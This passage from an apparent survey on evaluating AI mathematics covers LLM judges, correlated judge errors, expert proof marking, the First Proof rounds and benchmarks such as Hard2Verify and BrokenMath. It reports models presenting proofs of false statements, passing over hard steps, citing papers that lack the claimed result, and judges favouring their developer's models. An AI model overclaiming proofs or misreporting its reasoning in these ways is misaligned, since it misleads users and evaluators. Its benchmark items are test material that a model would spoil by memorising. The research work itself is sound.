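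Evaluators could instead let the judge overrule the key, but the judge would then have to work out the correct answer itself. When Yan and colleagues took the key away, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, and all but the smallest of the 12 judges they tested this way lost between 6 and 19 points. A judge that is given the key but may overrule it should lose less. But it could still replace a correct answer with its own mistake, especially on hard problems.

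It is safer to have the judge mark by the answer key but report any key or problem that looks wrong for a person to check. Ballon and colleagues recommend allowing verdicts other than "correct" and "incorrect", including one for uncertainty. Their judges had no such option. When GPT-5 made justified complaints about missing figures or tables, GPT-5 mini marked all 28 complaints wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 of them wrong.

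### Combining a judge with fixed rules

Evaluators can also run a rule-based checker first and send only the rejected answers to a judge. Xu and colleagues designed TinyV, a small language model, for this purpose. The judge has fewer answers to check and can accept correct ones that the rules rejected.

The arrangement does not prevent the judge from accepting wrong answers. Suppose that the checker and the judge have the error rates that Gupta and Joshi cite for MATH-500 and make their mistakes independently. The combined grader rejects a correct answer only if both do, which happens for 10.4% × 16.2%, or 1.7%, of correct answers. But the checker rejects every wrong answer, so all of them go to the judge, which accepts 33.6%. The scaling factor for gaps between models, 1 − *f* − *r*, is then about 0.65, compared with 0.90 for the checker alone. Adding this judge would therefore make the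 grader worse at distinguishing between models, even though it would recover most of the correct answers that the checker rejects.

The judge's false acceptance rate is therefore the most important number for a combined grader, but Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's is unreported. Checking a judge against fixed rules can't measure this rate on the difficult answers. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, compared their answer grader with rule-based marking on multiple-choice science questions. The two agreed on all 72 answers that the rules could match to an option. The other 33 answers were in free form, which the rules couldn't mark, and nobody checked the grader's verdicts on them.

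### Why more judges help less than expected

Taking a majority vote among several judges can reduce errors if the judges tend to make different mistakes. If three judges each misjudge 10% of answers, the majority will misjudge only 2.8% when their mistakes are independent, but still 10% when all three misjudge the same answers.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured where real judges fall between these extremes. Nine language models from seven developers read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer and calculated how strongly the errors of each pair of judges were correlated. The average correlation, *φ*, was 0.391, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they always coincide. A standard formula from survey sampling converts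 this into an equivalent number of independent votes for *k* judges:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

At this correlation, five judges would provide the equivalent of about 2.0 independent votes, and no number of judges could provide more than 1/*φ*, or about 2.6. When all nine judges gave the same verdict, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy.

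Choosing judges from different developers made little difference. The average correlation was 0.39 between models from different developers and about 0.44 between models from the same developer, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Some of these methods assume that judges err independently. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* reports that this assumption can produce confident but wrong verdicts.

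The panel of nine was right 72.0% of the time, the best single judge 71.8%, and the average judge about 67.5%. Voting therefore has some value for an evaluator who doesn't know which judge is best. On Kohli's other three tests, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points.

The figure of two votes may not apply exactly to grading mathematics, because these tests were not mathematical and people often disagree about what a sentence implies. But the result was similar, 2.0 votes, on a test of choosing the better of two responses, where the correct choices were fixed in advance. In final-answer grading, judges can also share errors that come from the answer key, which Kohli's tests did not involve. If the key lists only four pairs, nine judges who must follow it will all reject a correct answer that gives infinitely many.

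A second judge is more useful for finding doubtful verdicts than for overruling the first. On Omni-MATH-2, a person who reviewed only the GPT-5 answers on which the two judges disagreed would read 338 answers instead of 4,181. This review would miss the errors that both judges make. On the benchmark's estimation problems, which Ballon and colleagues had set aside, the judges agreed on 88% of GPT-5's answers, but they often both marked good estimates wrong.

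## Grading the reasoning as well as the answer

A grader that checks only the final answer gives a correct guess the same score as a correct proof. A problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a high-school competition that requires written proofs, shows how much such a grader can miss. The problem asks for every positive integer *k* such that the average of C(*n*, 0)^*k*, C(*n*, 1)^*k*, …, C(*n*, *n*)^*k* is a whole number for every positive integer *n*, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* things from *n*.

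For *n* = 2, the three terms are 1, 2^*k* and 1, so the average is (2 + 2^*k*)/3. This is a whole number when *k* is even and never when *k* is odd, which rules out every odd *k*. A solver might then try two even values:

| | *n* = 2 | *n* = 3 | *n* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 2 | 2 | 5 | 14 |
| *k* = 4 | 6 | 41 | 362 |

All six averages are whole numbers. A solver who stops here and answers "every even *k*" would be right and would get full credit from a final-answer grader. But six examples don't prove that every even *k* works for every *n*, and proving it is the hard part of the problem.

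Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave this problem to 11 models and had experts mark the proofs. No model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7. In one attempt, QwQ concluded that the answer was all even numbers, but then gave 2 as its final answer because it assumed that the answer had to be a single number. On another problem, Google's Flash-Thinking model checked one family of polynomials and declared the result true in general.

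### Guessable answers

Some questions have so few possible answers that a guess is often correct. In another problem from the same competition, Alice and Bob play a game, and the solver must determine which of them has a winning strategy. A grader that checks only the final answer would mark a random guess correct half the time. Most of the models argued for Bob, but the correct answer is Alice.

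Epoch AI asked the mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath to make the problems "guessproof", so that nobody could find the answer without doing most of the mathematics. A blind guess has almost no chance if the answer is a large number or a complicated expression, but an informed guess is harder to prevent. A model can calculate small cases with a program and extend the pattern, or assume the step that took the author pages to prove. Contributors applied the rule unevenly. One treated it as a central constraint, while another later admitted that they hadn't fully taken it in.

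A high FrontierMath score was therefore weak evidence that a model could write proofs. In early 2025, OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved 32% of the problems when it could run Python, but Epoch AI measured 11% in its own test. On the USAMO that spring, o3-mini earned 0.9 of 42 points, or 2%. Guessing explains at most part of the gap, because FrontierMath also rewards wide knowledge and long calculations, and these models were already good at both.

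Newer models are more likely to label a guess as a guess. *ArXivMath*, a MathArena benchmark, consists of final-answer questions from recent research papers. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, GPT-6 Astra presented all 13 of its wrong answers there as guesses. A grader that checks only the final answer would still give full credit for a correct guess.

### How often a right answer has a valid proof

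Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, measured how often correct answers came with valid proofs. They took 112 final-answer problems from MathArena, collected solutions that ended in the correct answer, and had expert judges check the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy. Also requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%, leaving o3 with a correct proof for only 59.5% of its answers. The prompt had asked for full solutions, so any steps o3 left out were steps it had been told to include.

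These figures imply that o3's final-answer accuracy was between 85% and 90%. A grader that checked only final answers would then have accepted roughly two-thirds of the o3 responses that lacked a valid proof. If the benchmark is supposed to reward valid reasoning, that fraction is the grader's false acceptance rate. The rate was much lower for Gemini, so grading only final answers hid a large difference between two models that appeared about equally good.

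The corpus contains 5,062 proofs by six models for 1,010 problems, and the judges marked 43% of the proofs correct. Dekoninck and colleagues also examined more than 1,700 incorrect solutions and found only 114 in which the model admitted it could not solve the problem. o3 wrote all but five of those. The models date from the first half of 2025, so these rates should not be applied to current models.

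### How experts mark a proof

Olympiad markers give each proof between 0 and 7 points, following a marking scheme. The first problem of the 2025 USAMO fixes two positive integers *k* and *d*. It asks for a proof that, for every sufficiently large odd *n*, all the digits of *n*^*k* written in base 2*n* are greater than *d*. For example, 11³ is 1331, which has the digits 2, 16 and 11 in base 22. Petrov and colleagues divided the seven points as follows:

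| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Find a formula for each digit | 1 |
| Rearrange the formula into one that is easy to bound | 3 |
| Prove the bound | 2 |
| Choose a large enough starting value for *n*, and prove that *n*^*k* has at most *k* digits | 1 |

A scheme like this follows one solution, so markers have to decide how much credit to give any other approach. Experts grading for *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, were told to give full credit for any logically complete proof, whether or not it resembled the reference solution.

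International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems are worth 7 points each, and markers award partial credit sparingly. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* says markers usually give 1 or 2 points for meaningful steps that are still far from a solution, and 5 or 6 for a nearly complete proof with small flaws. A model can therefore score points without solving any problem. With a prompt that encouraged longer answers, Grok 4 scored 21% on the 2025 IMO, but none of its attempts earned more than 3 points on a problem.

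Petrov and colleagues had two markers score each proof independently, without knowing which model had written it. However, they evaluated five of the 11 models later and could not keep those models' proofs fully anonymous.

Developers who mark their own models' proofs may do so more generously than outside reviewers would. xAI reported that Grok 4 Heavy had scored 62% on the 2025 USAMO, including 5 or 6 points on some attempts at the two hardest problems. One of those problems asks for a proof that a set of whole cupcakes can be shared out in a certain way. Epoch AI's reviewer found that the model's solution proved this only if the cupcakes could be cut into pieces. The reviewer would have given the solution a lower score.

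For several of these datasets, two markers who disagreed discussed the proof until they settled on a mark. For *QEDBENCH*, a third expert decided. Dekoninck and colleagues had a coordinator review disagreements, and most arose because one marker had overlooked an error, which clearer instructions could not have prevented.

### How closely experts agree

The judges for the Open Proof Corpus had only to decide whether a proof was correct. On the roughly 10% of proofs that two judges marked, they agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

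(1 − *p*)² + *p*² = 0.904

This gives *p* = 5%. If judges were equally likely to err in either direction, the false acceptance and false rejection rates would both be 5%, and a true 10-point gain would appear as 9 points. But the calculation counts only errors that one judge makes alone. When both judges miss a subtle gap, their grades agree, so the real error rate may be higher, and it probably includes more false acceptances than false rejections.

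Partway through, Dekoninck and colleagues began giving the judges a list of potential problems in each proof, written by o4-mini, which could have introduced another source of shared error. The judges said the list helped them find errors faster. If it had also swayed them, they should have agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts more often, but the rate of agreement didn't change significantly.

Experts agree less often on exact marks. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which two experts marked 48 solutions to USAMO problems. They gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions and were within one point on 85%. A one-point disagreement on a single proof changes an olympiad total by only 2.4 percentage points (1 of 42 points), but a consistently stricter marker could lower a model's total by several percentage points.

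### Early attempts to replace the markers

Petrov and colleagues also had three language models mark the USAMO proofs. They gave each one the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of a marked proof. The table shows average totals out of 42 for five of the 11 models:

| Author of the proofs | Human markers | o4-mini as judge | Claude 3.7 as judge | o3-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
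| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 12.0 | 15.2 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.8 | 19.3 | 19.6 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 7.1 | 18.8 | 23.8 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 12.8 | 21.0 | 19.3 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 17.1 | 19.5 |

The human markers gave the best model 30% of the points and seven of the 11 models less than 5%. *Proof or Bluff?* states that the model judges inflated scores "by a factor of up to 22". That factor comes from o3-mini, which gave its own proofs 19.5 points where the human markers gave 0.9, and it is so large mainly because the human mark was close to zero. Averaged over all 11 models, the human markers gave 4.6 points, compared with 9.4 from o4-mini, 17.5 from Claude 3.7 and 18.7 from o3-mini. The judges therefore typically inflated scores by a factor of two to four.

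The judges also ranked the models in the wrong order. o3-mini put QwQ first and the May version of DeepSeek-R1 ninth, although the human markers had scored that version of DeepSeek-R1 highest. o4-mini was closer to the human marks overall, but it gave OpenAI's four models about 8.5 points too many on average and the other seven about 2.8 too many. Petrov and colleagues call this a bias towards models from its own developer. They also found that OpenAI's models wrote unusually clear solutions, so o4-mini may have been rewarding presentation.

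Models have since improved so much that these competitions no longer distinguish the best ones. In July 2025, experimental systems from Google and OpenAI scored 35 of 42 points on the IMO, well above any score in the USAMO study a few months earlier. MathArena has retired its olympiad benchmarks because of saturation and concerns about contamination. For the 2026 USAMO, one of the last of these benchmarks, MathArena had three models mark each proof and took the lowest mark. It then had people mark the proofs as well.

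At the 2026 IMO, official markers gave 30 points to a system based on Nvidia's Nemotron models, one more than it needed for a gold medal. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) also describes a proof of the sixth problem that the system found after the deadline. The models that checked the proof accepted it, but independent mathematicians gave it 4 of 7 points. The paper attributes the missed error to a blind spot that the checking models shared.

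### What an automatic grader needs

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, studied how to bring a model judge's marks closer to those of experts. They built ProofBench, a set of 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025, with 435 solutions, three per problem, each from a different model. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes from reference solutions, and experts considered about 85% of the schemes reasonable. Five experts marked the solutions. For the 41% of solutions that more than one expert marked, the marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

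The researchers gave each judge a reference solution, the marking scheme, both or neither. The table shows the average difference between the judge's mark and the expert mark, in points out of 7:

| Judge | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
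| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every judge much more than the reference solution did. Adding the reference solution to the scheme helped o3 slightly but made the other four judges less accurate. The best grader was the median of five o3 runs, each given the scheme and the reference solution, which reduced the average error to 0.93 points. Its marks were within one point of the experts' for 77.7% of the solutions, about ten percentage points below the rate at which the experts agreed with each other.

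Without a marking scheme or a reference solution, o3 had trouble judging how much progress a proof had made. On average, it marked weak proofs (0 to 2 points) 1.7 points higher than it did with both, and strong proofs (5 to 7 points) 0.8 points lower. This narrows the gap between weak and strong proofs by 2.5 points. A benchmark that used such a judge would understate the gap between weak and strong models, as a lenient answer checker does.

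Even the best configuration made mistakes that an expert would be less likely to make. It sometimes gave credit to solutions that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, even though their central claims were false. In other cases, it deducted points twice for the same flaw.

The experts' marks also depended on the scheme. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme instead of the one the experts had used, its marks differed more from theirs. Some of the judge's accuracy therefore came from allocating points to each step the same way the experts did. An evaluator who writes a new scheme can't assume that the judge's marks will be within 0.93 points of other experts' marks.

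Marking proofs as right or wrong avoids dividing up points, but it loses information. Ma and colleagues describe a solution to a 2025 IMO problem that an expert gave 6 of 7 points. A judge limited to accepting or rejecting proofs rejected it because of one incorrect inequality and one false side claim. That verdict is defensible if the benchmark is meant to count complete proofs. Pass/fail grading is less useful for comparing unfinished attempts, because a nearly complete proof and a blank page would get the same mark.

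Newer judges still fall short of experts. In October 2026, Ospanov and colleagues reported testing 20 models on the 48 USAMO solutions, to which they had deliberately added errors. None of the models matched the experts' marks as closely as the two experts matched each other's.

### First Proof

Olympiad problems have short solutions that use school mathematics, so an experienced marker can usually follow any correct approach. Research mathematics is much harder to grade. *First Proof*, published in February 2026, presented ten questions from its authors' research. They had proved the answers but not published them, and they posted the proofs online in encrypted form so that no model could find them. Anyone could try the problems for a week. There was no formal grading, but mathematicians discussed the submitted solutions on a message board. Some solutions were nearly impossible to check,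 according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, and it was hard to tell how much people had helped the models.

The organizers made the second batch, in June 2026, a formal benchmark. They collected ten new problems with unpublished human proofs of at most eight pages, each checked by an expert (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). The problems' authors also tried them on several leading models, none of which solved any of the ten. The organizers then ran four AI systems themselves, with no human help and a limit of 24 hours. One was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses, programs that call existing models many times to propose, check and revise a proof.

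Thirty specialists met at Harvard for two days to referee the 39 solutions, which carried animal names such as Ocelot and Badger instead of the systems' names. Two or three referees reviewed each solution and could judge it essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. The organizers used their reports to reach a single verdict, and a solution passed if it was judged essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

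A flawed proof passed if it needed only minor revisions. Referees had to classify a revision as minor if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix the error and would not need to check the correction. Bad writing or missing citations could not make a correct proof fail.

Seven of the ten problems received a passing proof from at least one system, but each system's own score was less certain. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, gives the best system's result as "six or seven" and GPT-5.5 Pro's as four to five, because some proofs were borderline between minor and major revisions. The best system was ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University. Its developers' paper, *ProofCouncil* (2026), leaves Problem 10 out of the analysis and counts six passes, while the organizers later counted seven. With ten problems, one such decision changes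 the score by ten percentage points.

The referees' opinions varied too. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses the second batch to test automatic graders. It excludes one system's error-filled solutions and then keeps only the remaining solutions on which the referees agreed, which leaves 16 of about 30. The referees had four possible verdicts, so some disagreements may have been only about how much revision a proof needed. Even so, an evaluator should not treat a single referee's verdict on a research-level proof as the truth.

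The referees' reports also described faults that comparing final answers could not have revealed. The systems often explained routine steps in detail but passed quickly over the hardest one, calling it standard or citing a paper that didn't contain the claimed result. Several solutions to one problem copied phrases and notation from an earlier paper by the problem's author without citing it. On another problem, one system found a correct proof that differed from the human one and impressed the referees.

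### Negative marks and the October results

Refereeing wrong proofs takes up much of the experts' time. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, told Howlett that grading an AI-generated solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task". The organizers therefore introduced negative marks for the third batch, in October 2026. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, explains that an incorrect solution could score below zero for correctness, while a blank submission or a result acknowledged as partial scored zero. Submitting nothing may thus be better than submitting a proof in which the system has little confidence.

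First Proof (2026) reported results for five systems on ten new problems, again with 30 expert reviewers. ProofCouncil, now using GPT-6 Astra as its base model, solved nine problems, while GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. Every problem had a correct solution from at least one system. A system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, solved none, and all its submissions contained major errors.

| | Batch 2, solved | Batch 2, cost | Batch 3, solved | Batch 3, cost |
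|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 7 | $3,200 | 9 | $1,888 |
| OpenAI's model alone | 5 | $117 | 7 | $36 |

In October, ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone, but it cost about 52 times as much to run. This comparison doesn't include the cost of the reviewers' work.

First Proof presents the higher scores as an improvement, and the models probably did improve. But the problems in the third batch were new, their known proofs could be up to 12 pages long instead of eight, and the marking rules had changed. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two batches into a single success rate, and the same differences make it hard to measure progress between them. The samples are also very small. If the ten problems were drawn at random from a larger collection, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 55% to nearly 100% for a system that solved nine,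 and from about 35% to 93% for one that solved seven. The result for the Kimi K3 system is clearer, because it failed on the same ten problems that the other systems attempted.

The reviewers scored correctness separately from writing and citation. They found the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for exposition, even though nine of the ten were mathematically correct. A single combined score would not have shown whether a system was bad at mathematics or at explaining it.

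### Cost and coverage

Final-answer marking remains much cheaper. MathArena spends about $100 on model calls and one day of human review to build a monthly edition of ArXivMath; the August 2026 edition had 57 questions. A language model then marks the answers, and its verdicts agree with the established ones for 99.65% of responses to earlier editions. Anyone can repeat the marking or run it on a new model the same day. By contrast, *QEDBENCH* needed 48 experts and more than 1,000 hours of their time, and the second batch of First Proof needed 30 experts for 39 solutions, so both would be hard to repeat for every new model.

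Supporters of final-answer benchmarks can also cite *Beyond Benchmarks*, which reports a correlation of 0.95 between scores on ArXivMath and FrontierMath's Tier 4 across 28 models. This is good evidence that the two benchmarks measure much the same ability, despite their different authors and methods. But it is not evidence that the models can prove their answers, because neither benchmark checks proofs.

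BrokenArXiv, another MathArena benchmark, tests one aspect of reasoning without expert marking. Models are asked to try to prove statements that recent papers have shown to be false. Any proof must be wrong, so a model judge only has to decide whether the response claims to have one. A response earns 3 points for identifying the statement as false, 2 for admitting failure or openly changing the statement, 1 for changing it silently and 0 for claiming to have proved it. On 100 responses, the judge agreed with a human marker 95 times, and the human was wrong in three of the five disagreements.

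None of GPT-6 Astra's 168 responses to the August edition claimed to prove a false statement. Seventy-seven identified the statement as false, and the other 91 said that the model could not find a proof. This is a great improvement on the models in the Open Proof Corpus, which rarely reported failure. But a model that always answered that it could not find a proof would get two-thirds of the points, and no open-weight model scored higher than that. The benchmark can show whether a model claims to have proved false statements, but not whether its proofs of true statements are valid.

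For most evaluations, the practical choice is to mark all the final answers automatically and have experts read the reasoning behind a random sample of the accepted ones. If they find valid proofs for 90 of 100, the share of valid proofs among all accepted answers is probably between 83% and 94%. The evaluator should take a separate sample for each model, since o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar final-answer scores but very different shares of valid proofs. When two models differ by only a few points, or the task has no final answer, experts need to mark many more proofs, and at least two experts should read each proof.

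## Testing whether a grader can find wrong solutions

To find out how often graders miss errors and accept invalid proofs, researchers give them solutions that experts have already marked. The grader sees the problem and the solution but no answer key, and must decide whether the solution is wrong. In some tests, it must also identify the first wrong step.

### Why accuracy says little about detection

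Suppose 900 of 1,000 solutions are correct. A grader that accepts everything agrees with the experts 90% of the time and finds no errors. Another grader rejects 80 of the 100 wrong solutions, along with 108 of the 900 correct ones. It is far more useful, but it agrees with the experts only 87.2% of the time.

A test therefore has to report two rates. The detection rate is the share of wrong solutions that the grader rejects, or one minus its false acceptance rate. The false rejection rate is the share of correct solutions that it rejects. The first grader's rates are both 0%, and the second's are 80% and 12%. Many studies combine the two into a balanced F1 score, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of correct solutions accepted. The first grader scores 0 out of 100 and the second about 84. Balanced F1 is better than accuracy, but it still doesn't show whether a grader more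 often accepts wrong solutions or rejects correct ones.

Agreement between two graders can be misleading in the same way. Gupta and colleagues had pairs of open-weight models check 105 chains of reasoning that another system had approved. The models accepted between 89% and 94% of the chains, so two models would have agreed more than 80% of the time even if their verdicts were unrelated. Corrected for chance, their agreement was close to zero, although having so few rejections also lowers that statistic. The study had no expert marks, so it couldn't establish which verdicts were right.

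### Natural and planted errors

Test makers can collect mistakes that models make on their own, plant mistakes in correct solutions, or ask models to prove false statements. Collecting natural mistakes takes a lot of time because experts have to find them. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that marking one solution took an average of 90 minutes and reviewing the marks took another 63. Planting mistakes takes much less work, and the test maker knows where the error is. PRMBench, for example, uses a language model to insert errors into correct solutions.

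A planted error usually contradicts the text around it. The earlier proof about pairing numbers used the fact that the first *k* − 1 odd numbers add up to (*k* − 1)². If somebody changes that sum to *k*² and leaves the rest alone, the next line will still use (*k* − 1)², and a grader can notice the mismatch without knowing the formula. A solver that checks six cases and concludes that every even *k* works leaves no such clue, because the rest of its solution is consistent with the false conclusion.

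The best matched comparison comes from hardware design. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) had 12 models review code for the same 42 designs, once with natural bugs, which language models had made while writing code, and once with planted bugs. The models missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%), and wrongly rejected the correct code at similar rates, 22% and 21%. A test with only planted bugs would have understated the miss rate for natural bugs by a factor of about three. Planted bugs were easier to find because they typically changed one visible symbol, such as an operator. The ratio may be different for proofs, but the same explanation applies.

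### From PRM800K to Hard2Verify

In 2023, OpenAI released PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in models' solutions to MATH problems. Its main use was to train process reward models, which score a solution step by step. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of its labels are wrong. A test based on those labels would count many of a grader's correct verdicts as errors.

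ProcessBench followed in 2024 and used the stricter expert marking described at the start. Graders had to find the first wrong step, but most of the problems had short final answers, and the solutions came from models that were weak by later standards. High scores on ProcessBench did not carry over to harder material. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, had a balanced F1 of 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify. Llama-3.3-70B's score fell from 58.0 to 2.5.

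For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues took 80 recent olympiad-level problems and collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Experts marked all 1,860 steps. They counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier error, even if its own logic was sound, and a solution as correct only if every step was. The table gives results for six of the 29 graders:

| Grader | Wrong solutions rejected | Correct solutions rejected | Wrong steps flagged | Correct steps flagged |
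|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.7% | 14.3% | 78.7% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.5% | 19.0% | 78.6% | 11.9% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 79.7% | 11.9% | 61.7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.9% | 2.4% | 43.7% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.3% | 2.4% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5% | 2.4% | 10.1% | 1.6% |

GPT-4.1 accepted 97.6% of the correct solutions, but it also accepted almost 80% of the wrong ones. The weaker graders mostly failed by accepting nearly everything. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equality at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, which graded the solution, accepted that step without mentioning the gap.

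The false rejection rates are less certain than the detection rates, because only 42 of the 200 solutions were fully correct. GPT-5 wrongly rejected six of those 42, or 14.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 28%. Accuracy is also misleading here, in the opposite direction from the earlier example, because a grader that rejected every solution would be right 79% of the time.

A grader can also reject a wrong solution for the wrong reason. GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 wrong solutions, but the published rates imply that the first step it flagged matched the one the experts had marked in only 107 of them. In the other 41, it either flagged a sound step or missed the original error and flagged one of its consequences. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 143 and found the right step in 81. This may not matter if the grader only has to decide whether a proof passes, but it matters a great deal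 if someone will use the grader's report to repair the proof.

Pandit and colleagues also compared how well three models wrote solutions with how well they checked their own steps. On most problems, a model judged a larger share of its steps correctly than it had written correctly. The researchers take this as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving. However, a model that accepted every step it had written would score the same on both measures, so scoring slightly higher on checking is weak evidence that a model can find errors.

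### IMO-GradingBench and newer tests

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* introduced IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 model-written proofs for 30 olympiad-style problems. Experts marked each proof from 0 to 7. A grader sees only the problem and the proof, and must call the proof correct (7 points), almost correct (4 to 6), partial (1 to 3) or incorrect (0). The four groups are about equally large, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The most accurate model in the paper, o3, was right 54.0% of the time.

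The same paper's automatic proof grader had a correlation of 0.93 with human marks on those 30 problems. The two results are compatible because the automatic grader had reference solutions and marking guidelines, and because the correlation compares models' average marks over all 30 problems, where errors on individual proofs partly cancel out. A grader can therefore put models in roughly the right order and still be unreliable about any one proof.

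Newer models do better when they have similar help. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) gave every judge a reference solution and found that the best inexpensive open-weight judges matched Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at deciding whether IMO-GradingBench proofs pass, while costing 10 to 100 times less. In an earlier comparison, inexpensive judges had trailed the leading models by about 10% in accuracy. The paper suggests that the reference solution reduced the work a judge had to do.

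*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) covers undergraduate and doctoral-level mathematics rather than olympiad problems. Its test for graders, VerifierBench, measures how accurately a grader judges a proof's validity and locates the error, and how good its reasons are. The paper also reports that general-purpose model judges remain sensitive to the prompt and to how the task is formulated, so a grader that does well on one test may be less reliable on another.

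### False statements offered for proof

Test makers can avoid marking proofs by asking a model to prove something false, since any proof it offers must contain an error. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) has 501 such tasks, built from 2025 competition problems. GPT-5-mini used each problem and its solution to write a plausible but false version. One original problem was to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version was to prove that it has none. A former IMO medallist refined the statements and discarded those that were obviously false. A second reviewer checked 100 of the remaining statements and found two that were nearly trivial to reject and one that might have been true.

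GPT-5 did best, but it still offered proofs of 28.5% of the false statements, compared with 33.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 70.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Difficulty made a large difference. Among the tasks based on proof problems, GPT-5 offered proofs of 20.8% of the false versions when it could solve the original problem and 47.2% when it couldn't.

These rates reflect a model's tendency to follow the instruction to prove a statement, as well as its ability to detect errors. Telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the statement before proving it lowered its rate by 34.4 percentage points. Qwen3-4B offered proofs of 55.5% of the statements, but when Petrov and colleagues asked it to disprove the same statements, it tried to do so in 97.7% of cases. A grader that is asked a neutral question may therefore do better than the headline rates suggest.

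One experiment tested grading more directly. Two Qwen3 models each wrote four responses to each false statement, then chose the best by comparing them in pairs. This reduced the rate of false proofs by only 5.3 and 8.4 percentage points. The reduction would have been far larger if the models had chosen a response without a false proof whenever they had written one. They often preferred a false proof to an honest answer.

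BrokenArXiv, the 2026 successor described in the previous section, also began with altered versions of true theorems. GPT-6 Astra has saturated that first version. Since August 2026, the benchmark has instead used claims that researchers had proposed or left open before a new paper refuted them. One task concerns finite groups in which the order of multiplication can matter. It asks for a proof that, in some such group with an odd number of elements, exactly 1 in 17 ordered pairs give the same product in either order. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports these scores, alongside the models' October scores on the final-answer questions of ArXivMath:

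| Model | ArXivMath, October | BrokenArXiv, August | BrokenArXiv, September | BrokenArXiv, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4% | 86.3% | 82.7% | 80.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.8% | 77.4% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45.7% | 64.3% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 38.3% | 46.7% | 49.7% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.0% | 54.2% | 49.7% | 39.8% |

Gemini 4 Argon is much better than Kimi K3.1 Pro at answering research questions but clearly worse at handling false claims. Gemini 4 Argon's October average was 39.8%, well below the two-thirds that a model would get by always admitting failure, so at least 40% of its responses earned one point or none. Responses get such low marks for giving a false proof, silently changing the statement, or offering an altered version that the source paper still contradicts. An evaluator who chose a grader only by its problem-solving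 scores could easily choose a poor one.

### Rejecting a proof after one reported error

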